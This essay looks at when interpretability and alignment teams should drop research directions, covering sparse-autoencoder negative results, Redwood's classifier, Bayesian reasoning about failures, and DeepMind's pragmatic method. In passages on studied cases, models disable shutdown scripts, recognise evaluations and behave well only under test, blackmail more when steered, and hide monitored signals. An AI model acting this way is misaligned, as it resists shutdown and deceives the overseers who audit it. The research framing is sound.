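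Secrecy also made it harder for newcomers to decide what to work on. The critics of Redwood recalled that, between about 2015 and 2017, people had recommended MIRI's research to newcomers largely because they trusted its staff, since MIRI had published little that outsiders could assess. MIRI's admission in 2020 gave newcomers a reason to be more cautious about such recommendations, but they still could not judge the research for themselves.

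### What others can do with an announcement

An announcement can save other people from repeating a failed experiment, but only if it describes the experiment in enough detail. Smith and colleagues said which model, layer, datasets and jailbreaks they had used, so another group could decide whether its own plan was different enough to be worth trying. Conjecture's conclusion that its work on polytopes had little practical value is less helpful, because it doesn't describe a test that the method failed.

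A reader's comment on the DeepMind post describes repeated work that a more prominent report might have prevented. In 2023, researchers in MATS, a training programme for people new to alignment research, found that linear probes classify well but give directions that are useless for steering, while subtracting one group's average activation from the other's worked well for both. Their results appeared in a single figure of a longer paper, and one of the researchers commented that a separate paper might have been better. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. Their study was much larger and so wasn't wasted, but people working on steering might have learned the main lesson well over a year earlier.

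Others disputed Google DeepMind's and Redwood's conclusions soon after publication, and both disputes produced information that the original announcements didn't contain. Readers disputed MIRI's announcement too, but they were mostly confused about which research MIRI was cutting back.

Finally, other researchers can take over the work. Even if nobody wants to continue the method in its old form, a failed experiment can become a test for later versions. Smith and colleagues gave the example of Farrell and colleagues' attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which other researchers turned into part of SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Work on such tests has continued since the DeepMind team stepped back. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which evaluates sparse autoencoders on realistic synthetic data, cites the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. This doesn't show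 that the DeepMind announcement led anyone to take up the subject.

Inviting others to continue the work may also produce no follow-up. Ziegler listed changes that might have made the injury classifier succeed, and readers replied to dmz with ideas, including a method from Meta that steers a generator away from unacceptable text as it writes. A later reader asked whether there were plans to repeat the project with newer, larger models, but got no answer.

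### How many negative results go unpublished

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks. They knew of only two, the study by Farrell and colleagues and one in which Chaudhary and Geiger found that sparse autoencoder latents were worse than ordinary neurons at separating different kinds of geographic information.

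It seems more likely that researchers had hardly run any such tests than that they had run them, got bad results and kept quiet. Kantamneni and colleagues could name only one more success than failure on practical tasks, and researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by measures such as reconstruction error. A researcher who designs an autoencoder to reconstruct activations better, and then tests it on reconstruction, will seldom get a negative result to publish.

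More negative results appeared once people started running these tests. In its post a month later, the DeepMind team also mentioned very recent work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In that work, linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than sparse autoencoder probes did.

It is hard to know how often machine learning experiments go unreported, because nobody can count them, but the cases here show some of the reasons. MIRI deliberately kept its results private. Redwood's critics reported that a significant part of its research had never appeared in writing. Some reviewers of their critique had seen unpublished Redwood work and thought it was generally worse than the published work, and the critics believed this was one reason Redwood had held it back. If they are right, Redwood's published record made its research look more successful than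 it was, even if nobody intended to mislead.

The critics estimated that writing up a project takes about 10–20% of the time spent on it, and thought that a project worth doing is usually worth writing up. They believed Redwood's main concern was that much of its research was meant to guide its own next steps, and that preparing it for outsiders would take time from other work. Spending that time is particularly unattractive after a failure, because the team has just decided that its time is better spent elsewhere, and another few weeks of writing would mostly benefit other people.

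A disappointing project can also appear in the literature as a success. NeurIPS accepted Redwood's classifier paper, which reported that adversarial training had made a classifier harder to attack. According to Redwood's academic adviser, the reviewers mostly liked that people, instead of a mathematical formula, defined what counted as a failure, which was the part Redwood had cared less about. Someone who searched only for conference papers would miss the team's view, given in a forum post, that the results were weaker than it had hoped.

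## How far does a failed experiment justify cutting a whole direction?

An experiment can fail because the research direction is flawed, or because of how the team carried out the work, the task it chose as a test, or the models and tools available at the time. If the direction is flawed, other projects within it will probably fail too, but otherwise a better-run project or a better-chosen task might succeed. The team usually can't tell which is the case. Soares, for example, had three explanations for the failure of MIRI's 2017 research and no way to choose between them.

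Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that scientists can't test a hypothesis by itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with many other beliefs, such as how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they know that the hypothesis or at least one of the other beliefs is false, but not which.

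When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the belief that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the predictions, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan did not exist, and nobody explained the orbit satisfactorily until Einstein's general relativity. Duhem hoped that scientists' "good sense" would tell them when to abandon a hypothesis, but according to the encyclopedia entry this probably doesn't help much, since the same sensible move worked for Uranus and failed for Mercury.

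Google DeepMind's prediction about harmful requests also depended on the assumptions that its sparse autoencoders had learned the model's concepts, that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few of them, and that a classifier limited to those few would ignore accidental cues. The result showed only that at least one assumption was wrong. Smith and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to tell the fundamental problems of sparse autoencoders from the fixable ones.

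### How much one failure should change an estimate

A team can lower its confidence in a direction without knowing exactly where the fault lies. The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose a team thinks a new tool has a 30% chance of being a major advance and a 70% chance of being a minor one. It expects a major advance to beat the baseline on a given task half the time, and a minor one to do so a tenth of the time. The tool then loses to the baseline. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is a major advance is now

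(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.78 ≈ 19%

The numerator is the chance that the tool is a major advance and loses, and the denominator is the total chance that it loses. The estimate falls by only about a third because even a major advance would lose half the time.

More failures further lower the estimate of a direction's promise, but how much depends on whether the failures are independent. If a flaw in the same set of autoencoders caused all of them, the later failures add little evidence beyond the first.

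| Result | Chance of this if the tool is a major advance | Chance of this if it is a minor one | New estimate that it is a major advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 50% | 90% | 19% |
| Four independent failures | 6% | 66% | 4% |
| Four failures, in two pairs that always give the same result | 25% | 81% | 12% |
| Four failures that always give the same result | 50% | 90% | 19% |

The negative results on sparse autoencoders partly justify cutting the whole direction. The studies covered different tasks, which strengthens the case, but they relied on some of the same models and autoencoders, which weakens it.

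Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) also note in *Position* that the failures in probing, steering and unlearning all began with a named concept, which researchers then tried to detect, add or remove. In the successes they cite, researchers looked for concepts they had not named in advance, such as those that predict whether readers will engage with a news headline or those a language model represents while adding numbers.

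Peng and colleagues also think the losses on known concepts have ordinary explanations, such as information missing from the latents and the ease of prompting a model to mention a topic. If this is right, the failures are nearly the same failure repeated, and they are weak evidence about whether autoencoders are good at discovery. However, they divided the tasks into these two groups after seeing the results, and one of their two main successes was Movva's own work.

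The same arithmetic helps to explain why Smith and colleagues gave little weight to any one negative result but a lot to the shortage of positive ones. How encouraging a few successes are depends on the number of attempts. With the numbers above, a win in a single attempt would raise the estimate from 30% to 68%, because a minor advance seldom wins. One win in four independent attempts would leave the estimate at about 27%, and one win in ten would lower it to about 1%.

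That makes the number of serious attempts important, but nobody knows what it is. Few groups had compared autoencoders with good baselines on practical tasks before 2025, so the lack of successes may be partly due to a lack of attempts. On the other hand, researchers who like a method tend to pick tasks that suit it, as the DeepMind team did when it chose harmful requests, so a loss on such a task should count for more.

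Smith and colleagues compared themselves to people with a hammer looking for a nail. They noted that a single success might be due to a well-chosen case, and that even several successes might not justify developing and training autoencoders.

### When the team carried out the experiment badly

Redwood's classifier raises a different problem, because the researchers doubted the quality of their own test. Suppose a team gives a direction a 30% chance of being sound and then tests it so poorly that a sound direction would pass only 20% of the time. An unsound one would never pass. After a failure, the chance that the direction is sound is

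(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.24 / 0.94 ≈ 26%

The estimate has barely changed. If the team had run the test well enough that a sound direction would pass 90% of the time, the same failure would have lowered the estimate to about 4%, as much as four independent failures did in the earlier example.

Redwood Research claimed that it had not demonstrated a negative result about adversarial training. It concluded only that nobody should expect to make a system robust in a difficult setting "easily", by which it meant while making lots of mistakes. It thought the project gave little evidence about easier settings and better execution. Even this narrower conclusion counts somewhat against the direction, since a method that works only when a team makes few mistakes is less useful to teams that would have to rely on it.

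The problem with the 20% is that it was estimated after the failure. Redwood initially put all its technical staff on the classifier, so it presumably thought a sound method had a fair chance of passing. If its researchers would have put that chance at 70%, the failure should have lowered a 30% estimate to about 11%. The difference between 11% and 26% comes entirely from deciding afterwards that the work was poor, and a team can say that about almost any failure.

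Gershman (2019) discusses how people can protect a theory from contrary evidence for as long as they can think of new supporting assumptions. Psychologists usually regard this as a flaw, but it led astronomers to discover Neptune.

One way to tell an explanation from an excuse is to look for evidence of poor execution that doesn't depend on the final result. Redwood's follow-up experiments showed that the classifier had learned little from its adversarial examples, a fault anyone could have found without knowing whether injuries got past the filter. Redwood had less support for its suggestion that more blatant training examples would have helped, since it hadn't tried them.

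The other way is to remove the fault and try again. Redwood partly did this when it moved to tasks that a program could check, which removed the slow human labelling. It again made less progress than it wanted and stopped after several months. The second result is stronger evidence than the first because slow labelling, one of the main excuses, no longer applied, although it may reflect Redwood's skill in this area as much as adversarial training itself. Other developers later attacked and retrained the classifiers that protect chatbots, so the direction was not hopeless.

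Philosophers disagree about whether probabilities solve Duhem's problem. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard probabilistic solution begs the question against people who think there is no solution, and offers another probabilistic one. A research team has a more practical difficulty, because its answer depends on whether a sound method would have passed 20% or 70% of the time, and the team can't look this up.

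### What Sam Marks thought the DeepMind test could show

Sam Marks and the DeepMind team disagreed about how often a good sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe. Marks leads a group at Anthropic that aims to oversee AI systems by checking their internal reasoning for anything suspicious, rather than by judging whether they behave well, according to MATS's *Samuel Marks*.

In the exchange on X, Neel Nanda said people had originally hoped that sparse autoencoders would find things nobody had anticipated, represent concepts crisply, and break a model's activations down completely into such concepts. He said the team had tested the last two hopes, and that a complete and crisp breakdown should have done better at detecting harmful requests.

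Marks replied that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which was a separate question from either hope. He thought that even if an autoencoder divided the activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might still generalise no better than an ordinary linear probe. He had already found the arguments for expecting better generalisation somewhat weak, though he was glad the team had tested the idea.

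His objection changes the arithmetic a lot. Suppose that, on tasks like this one, a major advance would beat the baseline only 15% of the time instead of 50%, and a minor advance would still beat it 10% of the time. One failure then lowers the estimate from 30% to 29%, and four independent failures lower it only to about 25%.

Smith and colleagues had already conceded part of this, saying that in hindsight they doubted even an ideal autoencoder should be expected to perform best on unfamiliar data. They found it "unexpectedly hard" to judge how much any practical result should change their minds, but still thought this one was a bad sign for practical use.

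Nanda replied to Marks that if people justify autoencoders by their usefulness, then autoencoders should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He counted the loss on that task against autoencoders, whether it happened because harmful intent wasn't a true concept or because the team's autoencoders were poor.

Marks and Nanda were partly answering different questions. Marks asked whether autoencoders find a model's concepts, and Nanda asked whether a team should keep working on autoencoders. Nanda's question is more relevant to deciding where people should work, but his answer holds only if detecting harmful intent is typical of the tasks that matter, and Marks didn't think it was.

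### Which direction should take the blame

Marks also thought that some of the bad news applied to interpretability as a whole and only partly to sparse autoencoders. He agreed that their inaccurate reconstructions and vague latents were reasons to doubt autoencoders in particular, at least for people who had expected better. But when autoencoders lose to a simple method that requires no understanding of a model's internals, he argued, the task didn't need interpretability, and any other interpretability technique would probably have been unnecessary too.

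How much a negative result counts against a whole direction, rather than one technique, depends on the baseline. In Anthropic's auditing contest, searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good way to find the model's hidden goal. Marks took this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability is needed less often than he had thought, since the search doesn't look inside the model. By contrast, Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in datasets using linear probes, which are arguably an interpretability technique too, so their result counted against autoencoders but not against interpretability as a whole.

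Marks doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only to classify inputs. In his view, the harmful-intent result mainly shows interpretability as a whole doing worse than ordinary machine learning.

Marks applied the same standard to his own work. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* describes a task in which a classifier must tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can succeed by learning gender. He and his co-authors developed a method called SHIFT that finds the parts of a model related to gender and switches them off.

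He later learned that a much simpler method was competitive: deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training the classifier. He wrote that he would worry SHIFT was only "fancy token deletion" until somebody found a task on which deletion failed and SHIFT worked. The better baseline made the published success much weaker evidence.

If Marks is right about what caused the negative results, a team that replaces sparse autoencoders with another interpretability method may be cutting too little. Google DeepMind's researchers first moved to other questions about models' internals, but by December 2025 they were describing a broader programme that included much work outside mechanistic interpretability. That broader programme is closer to what Marks's argument implies, although the team reached it by its own reasoning.

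### Where Marks expects interpretability to help

Marks developed his view of better tests in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. If people can easily get a model to show a behaviour and can recognise it, he expects ordinary machine learning to do at least as well as interpretability, because they can collect and label examples and train the model or a classifier on them. The DeepMind team had over 4,000 labelled training examples of harmful and harmless requests, so by this rule it should have expected the linear probe to be hard to beat.

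He expects interpretability to be useful when something prevents people from collecting the right data or judging the behaviour. In one of his examples, every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every X-ray without it comes from another, so a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the hospital. Fixing the data might mean moving sick patients between the hospitals. Another example is a model that pretends to be aligned until it is certain it can act without anyone stopping it. It would behave exactly like an honest model on every input testers could construct, but it would be thinking about different things. A third is a model that cheats on programming tasks too subtly for reviewers to notice, even though it knows it is cheating.

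Under Marks's approach, in a fairer test of autoencoders, people would read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. The DeepMind team chose latents automatically in its experiment, although it had used some latents to clean its data.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the situation Marks described would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as they put into interpretability. Marks partly agrees, since he advises people outside research to try getting better data first. Another commenter, apparently from the DeepMind team, compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. The commenter said both are useful for a first look, but a method trained on labels will probably work better once somebody has a hypothesis. The commenter also thought it unclear whether autoencoders were better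 even at suggesting hypotheses, since methods that only observe a model's behaviour don't need the same extensive setup.

Marks estimated that perhaps 35% of the expected value of interpretability came from discovering problems nobody had anticipated, and suspected that Nanda and the second commenter put almost all of the value there. Marks thought most of the value came from judging a model's reasoning when no available data isolates the part people care about.

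This makes it difficult to say what would change his mind. He thinks interpretability is most suitable for problems where behaviour doesn't reveal the right answer, so researchers can't easily check whether interpretability has found it. He suggests artificial versions where the researchers know the answer, such as a model trained to keep a secret word. If simple questioning consistently worked better than interpretability on such tasks, that would be much stronger evidence against interpretability than the harmful-intent result.

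### Leaving a direction that might still succeed

A team doesn't have to prove that a direction is hopeless before leaving it. Laudan made a similar point about scientific theories in *Demystifying Underdetermination*. He argued that a belief can be unreasonable to hold even if scientists can't show that it is impossible to reconcile with the evidence.

A team may reasonably stop working on a direction that it still thinks could succeed. Suppose that continued work on a tool is worth 10 units if the tool is a major advance and 1 unit if it is a minor one. At the original estimate of 30%, continuing is worth 3.7 units on average. After one ordinary failure, the estimate falls to 19% and continuing is worth 2.7. If the best alternative is worth 3 after allowing for the effort of switching, that one failure justifies leaving, even though the tool still has almost a one-in-five chance of being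 a major advance. If the failed test was badly executed, the estimate falls only to 26%, continuing is worth 3.3, and the team should stay. If the alternative were worth only 2, it would take several ordinary failures to justify leaving.

A small loss of confidence in a direction can justify a large staffing cut if an alternative already looked nearly as good, so outsiders can't infer how badly an experiment went from the size of the cutback that followed.

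### If every team leaves at once

This reasoning can go wrong when several teams use it at the same time. Suppose three teams are working on a direction, and bad results lower the chance that it contains a major advance from 30% to 12%. If the advance exists, each team has a 50% chance of finding it, independently of the others. The first team then adds a 6% chance of finding the advance. The second adds 3%, because the first team would already have succeeded in half the cases where the advance exists, and the third adds 1.5%. Suppose also that each team could do other work worth as much as a 2% chance of the advance.

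Two teams should stay and one should leave. But each team, assuming the other two will stay, calculates that it would add 1.5% by staying, while other work would be worth 2%. If all three decide at once, they all leave, giving up a 10.5% chance of the advance for other work worth 6%, even though none of them miscalculated. Before the bad results, the first, second and third teams added 15%, 7.5% and 3.75%, so it made sense for all three to work on the direction.

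Teams that read the same papers and follow the same prominent researchers are more likely to leave a direction together. They may also judge their work by the same kind of test. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that people judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods, even though it has drawbacks those methods avoid. The work that passes this test survives, but it may not be the work that produced the most understanding. Abandoned directions also lose the people most likely to notice when a better model or a new technique has removed the original obstacle.

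Not all interpretability researchers have given up on understanding neural networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team said that more researchers should, "on the margin", join its more practical approach, but it did not say that everyone should. The same month, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* described a debate between this approach and the more ambitious goal of complete understanding.

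In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI gave his personal case for continuing ambitious interpretability research. He thinks a method people understand is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give warning before it fails. He also sees measurable progress. A 2022 explanation of how a model identifies an indirect object involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his group trains new models designed to be easier to interpret, whereas the older study explained an existing model.

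One critic in the comments thought Gao's goal of complete understanding was probably unattainable but still wanted most of the ambitious research to continue as part of the field's portfolio. Another commenter liked the practical approach but didn't want the field to give up the ambitious one entirely. They thought a direction should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its present results look very limited.

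## Can a team decide in advance when to stop?

Redwood's researchers had to judge the quality of their classifier test after learning that the classifier had failed it. A team can avoid this by agreeing before it starts on what result would end the project, or at least on a date to pause and reassess. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a working method like this in December 2025, in the same post where it gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks.

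### A goal, a proxy task and a time limit

The method starts from a goal concerning future systems, which Google DeepMind calls a "North Star". Because those systems don't exist yet, the researchers choose a proxy task they can measure on a current model. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would make them believe they had come closer to the goal. Reducing a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error fails this test because the team could not name a goal that a lower error served.

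The researchers then try every method that might work, starting with those that take the least effort. They can prompt the model, read the reasoning it writes out before answering, or force its answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is" and see how it continues. Steering vectors and linear probes also take little effort. The researchers develop something new only when these methods fail, and then use them as baselines. The team calls this "method minimalism" and admits that it has tended to prefer fancy techniques itself. Simpler methods are also more practical, since every extra part adds another setting to tune and more places for bugs. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called really simple and really boring.

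The team's study of models that resist shutdown shows how early this can end a project. A model was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they wrote in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They stopped there, without studying the model's internals. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so confusion about the instructions explained Gemini's behaviour but not every model's.

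Exploratory projects have no proxy task at the start. The researchers choose a setting that looks useful from several angles, such as transcripts from the training of a new model, and follow their curiosity for a fixed period. The team aims to get a good signal within two weeks or drop the idea. When time is up, the researchers look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found. The task can be as small as predicting that some change will have some effect, as long as they can state the prediction without interpretability concepts. Finding that a steering vector makes a model blackmail people more often counts for more than finding a latent that seems to represent tests. Researchers who have no such task may set one more fixed period, but the team advises against a third. Nanda said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers need something that helps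 them "fail fast", because most things they could try lead nowhere.

This stopping rule is incomplete because it sets a date without defining what counts as a good signal. The date is also flexible, because in the post's answers to objections the team says people can treat the limit as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas, as long as they decide to do so consciously. Someone who enjoys a project will usually still have ideas for it, which may be why the team also recommends talking to a person outside the project when the time is up.

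### Stopping a model from noticing a test

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The broad aim is to find out whether future models are aligned. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would defeat the audit, so the goal is to stop models from acting differently when tested. Sonnet 4.5 provided a proxy task because its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, and the researchers concluded that it had recognised the tests.

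The model could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's researchers instead subtracted a steering vector made from two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

A stopping rule for this project needs two measurements, how often the model shows signs of recognising a test and how often it misbehaves. The researchers should adjust the vector to reduce only the first, because adjusting it until the model misbehaved would produce the very result they were testing for. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work at Anthropic, found that several vectors completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, and his team had to explore further to see what was going on. If they had planned to stop as soon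 as the model no longer mentioned the test, they would have ended the project too early.

Google DeepMind doesn't say what result should end such a project, but a team could write down something like this before starting:

| Model mentions the test | Misbehaviour | Likely meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as before | Any | The method doesn't suppress awareness | Try the next cheapest method, and stop if none is left when time runs out |
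| Much less often | Unchanged | The model is well behaved, or it still recognises the test silently | Measure awareness another way, such as with a probe, before stopping |
| Much less often | Higher, even on prompts that look like real use | The vector itself makes the model worse | Discard the vector |
| Much less often | Higher only in tests | The model had been behaving well for the test | End the project as a success and repeat it on another model |

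The third row covers the DeepMind team's own concern that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause the behaviour it seems to reveal. The team doubts that this happened with Sonnet. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a different kind of experiment with a similar result. Researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested, and its covert behaviour increased.

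Suppressing evaluation awareness may not always increase misbehaviour. A June 2026 entry in Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* is titled *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. If a model does, suppressing its awareness would make its test results look better, and a team that had decided beforehand to count only a rise in misbehaviour as success would misread them. A vector that works on today's model might also fail on the larger one the goal is about, because awareness may grow with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that awareness increased steadily with size across 15 open models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters.

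### What the method takes for granted

The DeepMind team warns that researchers can optimise a proxy task too hard. In its example, a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a benchmark made of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal, and to test on different data.

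The essay *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the approach but objects that it never explains how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. A bad proxy can keep a project going when it should stop. The team's reconstruction scores kept improving through 2024, so the team would have continued under any rule tied to them.

The method also assumes that research should pay off within about ten years. The team gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years, because it thinks those are the most important cases to influence. It believes quick feedback would help even if AGI were 20 years away, but accepts that people who are confident of a long wait won't share its urgency. It thinks some problems have no good proxy yet, such as detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words. The team would rather wait to work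 on that problem until it knows what such models look like.

The paper calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't claim that it should end. It leaves open the possibility that the approach would work with more time. Team members also disagree about how much undirected science the field should support.

### Discoveries with no use in view

One safety researcher replied to the post that the most important breakthroughs rarely had a visible path to practical use. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. They might have chosen other problems if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. The researcher worried that reasoning about impact itself steers people away from deep questions.

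*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case with the telescope. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, describes how Galileo impressed the Venetian senate by showing it distant ships, then pointed his telescope at the sky with no such practical use in mind and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had been struggling with the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed. With that correction, the story is evidence against requiring researchers to name a practical use first. It is weaker evidence against the time limit, because Galileo had a question in mind and the telescope gave him evidence on it.

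Interpretability has its own examples of unplanned benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, says that the discovery of induction heads (parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in the text) led to better designs for a rival type of network. Lists of such examples leave out the investigations that led nowhere, so they show that unplanned benefits happen but not how often. Another of the essay's examples fits the DeepMind method well, because in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used their new way of explaining image classifiers to find one that was state-of-the-art.

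Rohin Shah, who leads the wider safety team at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. The critic replied that such engineering reduces risk only with some luck, whereas principled science is more likely to help whatever happens, and people would know in advance if the science had worked. They disagree mostly about how risk gets reduced. Someone who agrees with Shah has good reason to want quick feedback, but on the critic's view that feedback would be expected to favour the wrong projects.

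The DeepMind team conceded that the objection might be right, but replied that many researchers find curiosity-driven work the most appealing, so the field probably does too much of it already.

### What two weeks of silence can show

A short time limit treats quick and slow ideas differently, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that a fifth of ideas are good, that a good one shows promise within two weeks half the time, and that a bad one misleadingly does so 5% of the time. If two weeks pass with no sign of promise, the chance that the idea is good falls to

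(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.10 / 0.86 ≈ 12%

Now suppose the idea is slow and shows promise within two weeks only 5% of the time even if it is good. After two weeks without promise, the chance that it is good is still 20%. The two weeks have provided no evidence, so a team that drops the idea does so only because the time is up.

Dropping a slow idea after two weeks could still be sensible. In six months, a team can try 13 ideas for two weeks each or spend the whole time on one. Trying 13 is the better plan unless slow ideas are worth much more than quick ones. The DeepMind team allows longer limits where feedback is inherently slow, as in designing new kinds of network. It also suggests keeping a hard problem and changing only the approach every two weeks, which would give slow problems more time but not slow approaches.

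The rule of trying simple methods first also favours methods that work on current models. Another commenter expected that forcing the opening words of an answer works on these models partly because they don't expect it, and that smarter models would be harder to catch this way. A team that stops when the simple method works might then have nothing ready when it fails. The commenter suggested training a test model to expect the trick and comparing methods on that model. One of the post's authors accepted this for testing a single, specific property, but doubted that people exploring artificial models freely would discover much that applied to real ones.

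### Measuring understanding and measuring effects

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay that criticised judging interpretability against simpler methods, distinguishes two ways of scoring a method. One is whether it teaches people something true about how a model works, and the other is whether it changes a chosen number, such as the rate of deception. The essay argues that a field can't keep both for long. The number is easier to read, so people come to treat it as the only form of progress and stop asking separately whether they have understood anything.

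The essay's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders of May 2026, which train a model to translate another model's activations into ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given explanation, and that the translator could describe structure that isn't there. If the translator reports that a model was thinking about being tested, the model may have had no such thought. The essay concludes that such tools could fail on both measures.

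The example shows a weakness in the tool but doesn't show that the emphasis on results caused it. Proxy tasks can also test understanding. The DeepMind team counts Anthropic's auditing contest, in which researchers had to discover a model's hidden goal, as a proxy task that is entirely about understanding. In 2026 Nanda and his co-authors also released WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that tests how well translation tools like this one can read the intermediate results of a model's computation. If the right answers are known, a tool that invents thoughts should score worse. The concern in the essay applies more strongly to work such as the Sonnet 4.5 steering, which changed the model's behaviour without explaining how it recognises tests.

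In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares understanding a network to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect software while it runs. Without one, a programmer makes the code print messages, learns a little from each run, and often makes wrong assumptions that a debugger would have exposed at once. Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs good feedback, but he would get it from measures of understanding. One such measure replaces a model's activations with the values a human-readable explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs as well.

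Gao's test is stricter than the scores that misled the DeepMind team in 2024. An autoencoder can copy activations accurately with latents that nobody can explain, but it would fail Gao's test. According to Gao, however, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures he and his colleagues can think of. A two-week rule that used those measures would end every project, so researchers have to start with weaker ones and tighten them over time. The two sides differ because the DeepMind team would instead judge ambitious work by how useful it is on tasks.

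A commenter on Gao's essay gave another reason to continue the ambitious work. If developers use an internal signal to catch bad behaviour and train models against it, they encourage models to hide the signal. With a deeper understanding, they could correct the cause of the behaviour instead. A proxy task on a model without such training wouldn't reveal this weakness, so a simple method could pass the test and fail once developers relied on it.

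### Leaving the objective test until last

The DeepMind team asked Lindsey how his practice compared. His five-person team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries things (probes, steering, forced openings) until it understands what is going on. He values an objective task as a final check, but doesn't find it particularly helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on it too much.

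The Sonnet 4.5 result began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and it turned out to blackmail more. So the DeepMind post's main example of working from a proxy task comes from a team that hadn't started with one. Lindsey supervised another project in which researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal, asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They had no objective question until they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They could then ask whether holding that direction high would make the model harder to jailbreak. A limit of two weeks plus a short extension might not have given them enough time to get that far.

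The DeepMind team thinks this works for Lindsey's group because the group has unusually good judgement and is often the first to look inside a new model, where there is plenty left to find. It doubts that the same is true of most readers. That seems fair as advice to a beginner, but it makes the rule mainly a safeguard for people who can't yet tell a promising direction from a dull one. Those people are also the least able to judge whether they have a good signal after two weeks.

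### What the team dropped in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, published in June 2026, reports a line of work that the team cut short. Comparing models was one of the directions the team had chosen when it left sparse autoencoders, and most earlier work on it looked at internals. By early 2026, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), a group that included Nanda and Conmy, had found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that methods based on ordinary language models could keep up with those that used internals. The June project took this further by having a language model send prompts to two other models and report systematic differences in their answers, without access to the internals of either.

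The agents found real differences, such as that one Gemini model kept calling the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne. They also often identified behaviours that the team had planted through hidden instructions. The team then tried a Gemma model that others had trained to assume its user was a woman. The agents reported several differences from the original model, such as shorter and plainer answers, and those the team checked seemed to be true. But the agents never found that the model assumed its user was a woman. The team "deprioritised this direction" after trying this one model.

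The team blamed the test model, arguing that the extra training had changed it in many other, more noticeable ways. There is some independent evidence for this, since the differences held up and the agents had done well elsewhere. But a model with a dangerous habit may also differ from its predecessor in many harmless ways, and a tool that reports only the harmless differences would not be much use. The decision to stop was quick and took little work, as the method is meant to allow. It is unclear whether the team followed a rule set in advance, because it mentions neither a time limit nor a result that would have made it continue.

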